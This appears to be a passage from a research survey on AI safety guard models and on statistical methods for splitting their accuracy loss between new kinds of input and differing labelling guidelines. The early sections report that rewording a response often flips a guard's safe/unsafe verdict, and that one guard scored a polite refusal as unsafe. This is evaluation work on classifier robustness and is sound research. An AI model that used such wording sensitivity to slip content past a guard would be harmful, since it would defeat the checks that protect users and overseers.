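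Each guard gave every version a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the cutoff between unsafe and safe. The table shows how often at least one rewording changed the verdict, grouped by the original response's score. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard model.

| Guard | Original score up to 0.25 (unsafe) | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 or more (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
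| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

These percentages overstate how often a single rewording changes a verdict, because a whole set of rewordings counts as changed if any one of them changes the verdict. With ten rewordings per response, a 7% chance of a change each time would produce a rate of about 50%. The unsafe group may also be very small, since several of its percentages match fractions with small denominators, such as 5/14 and 17/32.

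Some rewordings probably did change the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, human raters found only 64% of the pairs that the judging model accepted to be close in meaning. Accepting only the model's most confident answers raised this to 92%, but Pinneri and Louizos don't make clear how strict a cutoff they used for their main results. One of their examples rewords a formal statement that people must return to their "national jurisdictions" as "They should go back to their own country." Llama Guard 3's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, which may be correct because the new sentence is more hostile.

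The pattern in the table fits this concern. A language model that rephrases a hateful remark may soften it, in which case a guard should change its verdict from unsafe to safe. Rephrasing a harmless remark rarely makes it harmful, and verdicts changed on fewer than 1% of the confidently safe responses.

The refusals in the same study are better evidence of an input effect, because people wrote and checked them. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, and so labelled the second refusal unsafe. A polite refusal is harmless under all the guidelines discussed so far. The word "unsafe" may have been enough to cause the error.

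Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a response similar scores, without adding any human labels. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate of changed verdicts, averaged over the three groups, fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Across the six guards, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.3. Sensitivity to wording therefore seems to cause only a few of these guards' errors on BeaverTails. However, the training only reduced that sensitivity, and it may also have shifted the scores relative to the threshold.

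When the definition stays the same, changing the inputs can thus lower a guard's score by anywhere from a negligible amount to almost 30 points, depending as much on the guard as on the texts. When WildGuardTest was translated into Chinese, NemoGuard lost 21 points of F1 and PolyGuard lost 1. The guards that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on a single labelling scheme also lost very different amounts on the held-out datasets. For a guard trained on WildGuardMix, ToxicChat's queries are new mostly in style and topic, so we can't use HaloGuard's loss in Hindi to estimate how much of WildGuard's loss on ToxicChat comes from the inputs. Measuring that would require items from those two datasets that both definitions label alike, including enough borderline texts to represent the ones that the filter removes.

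## Can the causes be separated without new labels?

Researchers in other areas of machine learning often separate the causes of a loss of accuracy without relabelling any data. For a guard model, their methods need only the texts, each dataset's original labels and the model's verdicts. The methods compare source and target texts that look alike. If the model is still less accurate on the target texts, the two datasets may follow different labelling rules. The rest of the loss comes from differences in the kinds of text the datasets contain.

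### Two kinds of shift

Here X is a text and Y is its label, "safe" or "unsafe". An input shift is a change in the distribution of X, which means the target dataset contains different texts or the same kinds of text in different proportions. A label-given-input shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X, which means the same text is more likely to be labeled "unsafe" in one dataset than in the other. Many papers call an input shift "covariate shift" and a label-given-input shift "concept shift" or "outcome shift".

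Input shift corresponds roughly to the input effect, and label-given-input shift to the definition effect. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as a change in class boundaries, as when only one dataset's guidelines count quoted slurs as harmful.

But label-given-input shift covers more than different definitions of harm. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists different outcome definitions as one possible cause, along with measurement error and missing variables. In a safety dataset, measurement error would be label noise. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an example of a missing variable: whether a sentence with a racial slur is toxic can depend on who is speaking, and even human annotators struggle to judge it without knowing. The same sentence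 could therefore have different labels in two datasets with the same guidelines but different speakers.

### The shared-distribution method

A researcher can compare accuracy on similar texts only where both datasets contain them. Cai and colleagues therefore define an imaginary third set of texts, the shared distribution, which consists mainly of texts that are common in both datasets. If p(x) is the share of source texts with features x, and q(x) is the share of target texts with those features, their share of the shared distribution is proportional to:

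p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Nobody has to collect these texts. The researcher reweights each dataset to resemble the shared distribution:

1. Convert every text into features x, for example an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning.
2. Train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to predict from x which dataset a text comes from. Let π(x) be the probability it gives to the target.
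3. Give each source text the weight π(x) and each target text the weight 1 − π(x). If the datasets differ in size, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the target's share of all the texts.
4. Calculate the guard model's weighted accuracy on the source texts, A(M,s), and on the target texts, A(M,t), each under the labels that came with them. M stands for the shared mix of texts.
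5. Split the loss into three terms:

Total loss = [A(S,s) − A(M,s)] + [A(M,s) − A(M,t)] + [A(M,t) − A(T,t)]

The middle bracket is the label-given-input term, since both of its accuracies refer to the same mix of texts. The other two are input terms, one for moving from the source to the shared mix and one from the shared mix to the target.

Each source text's weight depends on π(x), the probability the domain classifier assigns to the text coming from the target. A source text with π(x) = 0.01 has almost no counterpart in the target, so it gets very little weight. A source text with π(x) = 0.75 is of a kind three times as common in the target as in the source, so it gets a large weight.

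Two kinds of text are enough to reproduce the earlier example, in which accuracy falls from 90% to 72%:

| | Direct requests | Conversational texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Accuracy on source, source labels | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Share of target | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy on target, target labels | 91.5% | 65.5% | 72% |

With datasets of equal size, π is 0.25 for a direct request and 0.75 for a conversational text. After weighting, the two kinds of input count equally in both datasets, so A(M,s) is (95 + 75)/2 = 85% and A(M,t) is (91.5 + 65.5)/2 = 78.5%. Of the 18-point loss, 5 points come from the shift from source to shared inputs, 6.5 from the change in labels for a given input, and 6.5 from the shift from shared to target inputs.

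The input terms add up to 11.5 points. These results equal the averages of the two re-annotation routes, because the shared mix here lies exactly halfway between the source and target mixes. Even if the weights are exactly right, with 1,000 texts in each dataset the label-given-input term has a margin of error of about ±3.9 points, compared with ±2.3 for re-annotation.

In another test of their employment model, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the census data. They trained the model on data from West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where accuracy fell from 70% to 61%.

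| Term | Loss in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Source to shared | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Label-given-input | 6.29 | 0.97 |
| Shared to target | 1.35 | 0.68 |

The method attributed three-quarters of the loss to label-given-input shift. The definition of employment was the same in West Virginia and Maryland, so a large label-given-input term does not prove that definitions differ. It can also arise when the inputs leave out relevant information. When the researchers added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A guard model that reads only the prompts in BeaverTails would be missing the chatbot's answer.

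### Shapley attribution and confidence intervals

Zhang and colleagues reweight the source data to resemble the target instead of using a shared distribution. This in effect estimates the accuracies that would otherwise require re-annotation. In the example, each conversational source text gets a weight of 3 and each direct request a weight of 1/3. That gives 0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 75 = 80%, the correct value of A(T,s). They then calculate the Shapley values from these accuracies.

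Their method can also divide a loss among more than two causes. In one test, they removed some older patients from the data of hospitals in the Midwestern United States, trained a model on the rest to predict deaths in intensive care, and applied it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to the patients' ages. Collecting more data on older patients and retraining the model reduced the rise by 36.6%.

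A similar analysis of a guard model might separate the effects of language, topic and wording. Researchers would first have to specify which of these factors influence the others, because the method takes that causal structure as given.

Feng and colleagues add confidence intervals. Applied to a guard model, their approach needs another model, m(x), which predicts the probability that the guard's verdict on a text matches the source label. The researcher averages these predictions over the target texts, then uses the source texts to correct them:

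A(T,s) ≈ average of m(x) on target texts + average of w(x)[c − m(x)] on source texts

Here c is 1 if the guard's verdict matches the source label and 0 if it doesn't, and w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in m(x) and w(x), so it is small when both are fairly accurate. In simulations, 90% confidence intervals built this way covered the true value close to 90% of the time as the samples grew, while intervals from simpler estimates did not.

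The method also estimates how much each variable contributes to the drop in accuracy. A model that predicts hospital readmission fell from 70% to 53% accuracy on heart-failure patients, mainly because the mix of patients differed. Two diagnoses, one of them a drug-induced or toxic condition, contributed most. A model that predicts whether people have public health insurance fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because people with the same recorded characteristics were not equally likely to have it in both states. Income contributed most to that drop.

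The individual numbers in a text embedding don't have a clear meaning the way income or a diagnosis does. To get a similar breakdown for a guard model, researchers would have to define features such as length, language or the presence of role-play.

### A test on toxic comments

No published study appears to have used these methods to explain why a guard model loses accuracy on another safety dataset. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) covers classifiers trained on WildGuardMix, but its statistical decomposition concerns how long a monitor takes to detect a shift, not how much accuracy the classifiers lose.

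The closest application is a small case study in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025). It examined a small language model trained to detect toxicity in CivilComments, a dataset of comments on online articles. The model was 1.3 points less accurate on comments that mention women than on the rest. The researchers used the model's embeddings to test whether either kind of shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in any subgroup containing at least 5% of the comments.

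They found such a subgroup for input shift (p rounds to 0.00) but no evidence of one for label-given-input shift (p = 0.83). Using GPT-4o and manual review, they found that the affected comments about women more often discussed politics, society, race and identity.

All the comments come from one dataset, so we expect no difference in guidelines. Encouragingly, the test did not register a change of topic as a change of definition. However, the study can't show whether the test would detect two conflicting sets of guidelines. It also shows only whether some subgroup has a large loss, not how much of the 1.3 points comes from each cause.

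### When the datasets barely overlap

User logs and prompts written for test sets differ in length, tone and formatting, so a domain classifier may be able to tell which dataset almost every text came from. Suppose that each dataset in the example had 1,000 texts, and that direct requests made up 99% of the source texts and 1% of the target texts. The label-given-input term would still be 6.5 points on average, but it would depend heavily on the 10 conversational texts in the source and the 10 direct requests in the target, so its margin of error would be about ±17 points.

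Reweighting the source to match the whole target would rely on even fewer texts, because each of the 10 conversational source texts would count 99 times. Singh and colleagues keep the domain classifier's probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% to stop a few texts from dominating. These limits make the estimate more stable, but when they change a probability, the reweighted source no longer quite matches the target.

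If the source lacks one kind of text entirely, the shared-distribution method counts some of the definition effect as input shift. Suppose the source contained only direct requests, so accuracy on it was 95%. The shared distribution would also contain only direct requests, so the label-given-input term would be 95 − 91.5 = 3.5 points. The other 19.5 of the 23 points lost would count as input shift. Re-annotating the target would give 8 points for definitions and 15 for inputs. The shared-distribution method misses 4.5 points of the definition effect because the source has no labels for conversational texts.

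The overlapping texts may also be unrepresentative. In WildGuard's training data, the prompts most like ToxicChat's queries probably come from user logs, which OpenAI's moderation service labeled. A comparison based on these prompts would partly measure the difference between ToxicChat's rules and OpenAI's, and could provide little evidence about WildGuard's own guidelines.

### What the features leave out

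More detailed features can make the overlap smaller. If an embedding records formatting, the domain classifier can separate the datasets by details unrelated to harm. An embedding that records only the topic has the opposite problem, because it may give a quoted slur and a slur used as an insult almost the same numbers. A target dataset with more quotations would then seem to follow different labelling rules, even if its guidelines were identical.

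Cai and colleagues' test on satellite images shows how much the features can matter. They compared two models that classify land use, and used each model's internal features as x. They trained one model in the ordinary way and the other to produce features that look alike for older and newer images.

| Loss in points | Ordinary training | Training for similar features |
|---|---|---|
| Source to shared | 2.82 | 0.25 |
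| Label-given-input | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Shared to target | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

The images and labels were the same for both models and the total losses were similar, yet the share of the loss assigned to the label-given-input term went from about zero to 75%. The models make different errors, which may account for some of the change, but making the images look alike seems mainly to have moved loss from the input terms to the label-given-input term. A researcher studying a guard model should repeat the split with several embeddings. If that share changes this much between embeddings, it is poor evidence about the guidelines.

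### Why results from tabular data may not carry over

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the shared-distribution method to tables of census and traffic data. It examined 169 pairs of source and target, mostly different places, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Label-given-input shift caused most of the loss in 80% of the pairs according to the paper's introduction and 87% according to its main analysis.

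For example, an income-prediction model lost 10.3 points between California and Puerto Rico, and the method attributed 89% of that loss to label-given-input shift. When the researchers instead changed the mix of ages within California, the model lost 11.2 points, and the method attributed none of the loss to label-given-input shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025), a version of the same work, again finds that label-given-input shifts are the most common, across eight datasets.

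Liu and colleagues suspect that strong label-given-input shifts in tabular data come from missing features, such as local economic conditions that affect income but aren't in the table. They expect these shifts to be less common in images and language, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label, unless the labels are very noisy. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives a related reason for images, which is that good human labels are consistent from one image to another.

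Safety datasets often fail to meet that condition because their annotators follow different guidelines. Label-given-input shift could therefore be large for guard models too, but for a different reason than in census data. We can't infer its size from the tabular results or the expectation about language.

### Checking the estimate with a small sample

Re-annotating a few hundred texts can reveal a large error in the statistical estimate. Annotators label a random sample of target texts under the source guidelines. The researcher then calculates the definition effect twice, first counting all the texts equally and then giving each the weight 1 − π(x). The second result should roughly match the label-given-input term, because both refer to the same shared mix.

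In the two-kind example, changing the guidelines lowers accuracy by 3.5 points on direct requests and 9.5 on conversational texts. The unweighted definition effect is 0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 8 points, and the weighted effect is (3.5 + 9.5)/2 = 6.5. The weighted result confirms the statistical estimate. The gap between 6.5 and 8 shows that the guidelines conflict more often on texts that are rare in the source.

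If the weighted sample gave only 2 points, the other 4.5 points of the label-given-input term would probably come from missing context, noisy source labels or features too coarse to match similar texts.

With 300 texts, the unweighted result has a margin of error of about ±4.1 points, so this check can't confirm small differences. Annotators can use their time better by labelling more of the target texts that the domain classifier classifies with high confidence, since the shared-distribution method provides the least information about those. The researcher then has to reweight the sample to match the proportions of the full target dataset.

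Researchers can also test the method on data where they already know the answer. For example, they can split the OLID tweets at random and use the original offensiveness labels for one half and the AbuseEval labels for the other. Only the labels then differ systematically, so the two input terms should be close to zero. If they are not, the method is unlikely to work on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, where the texts differ as well.
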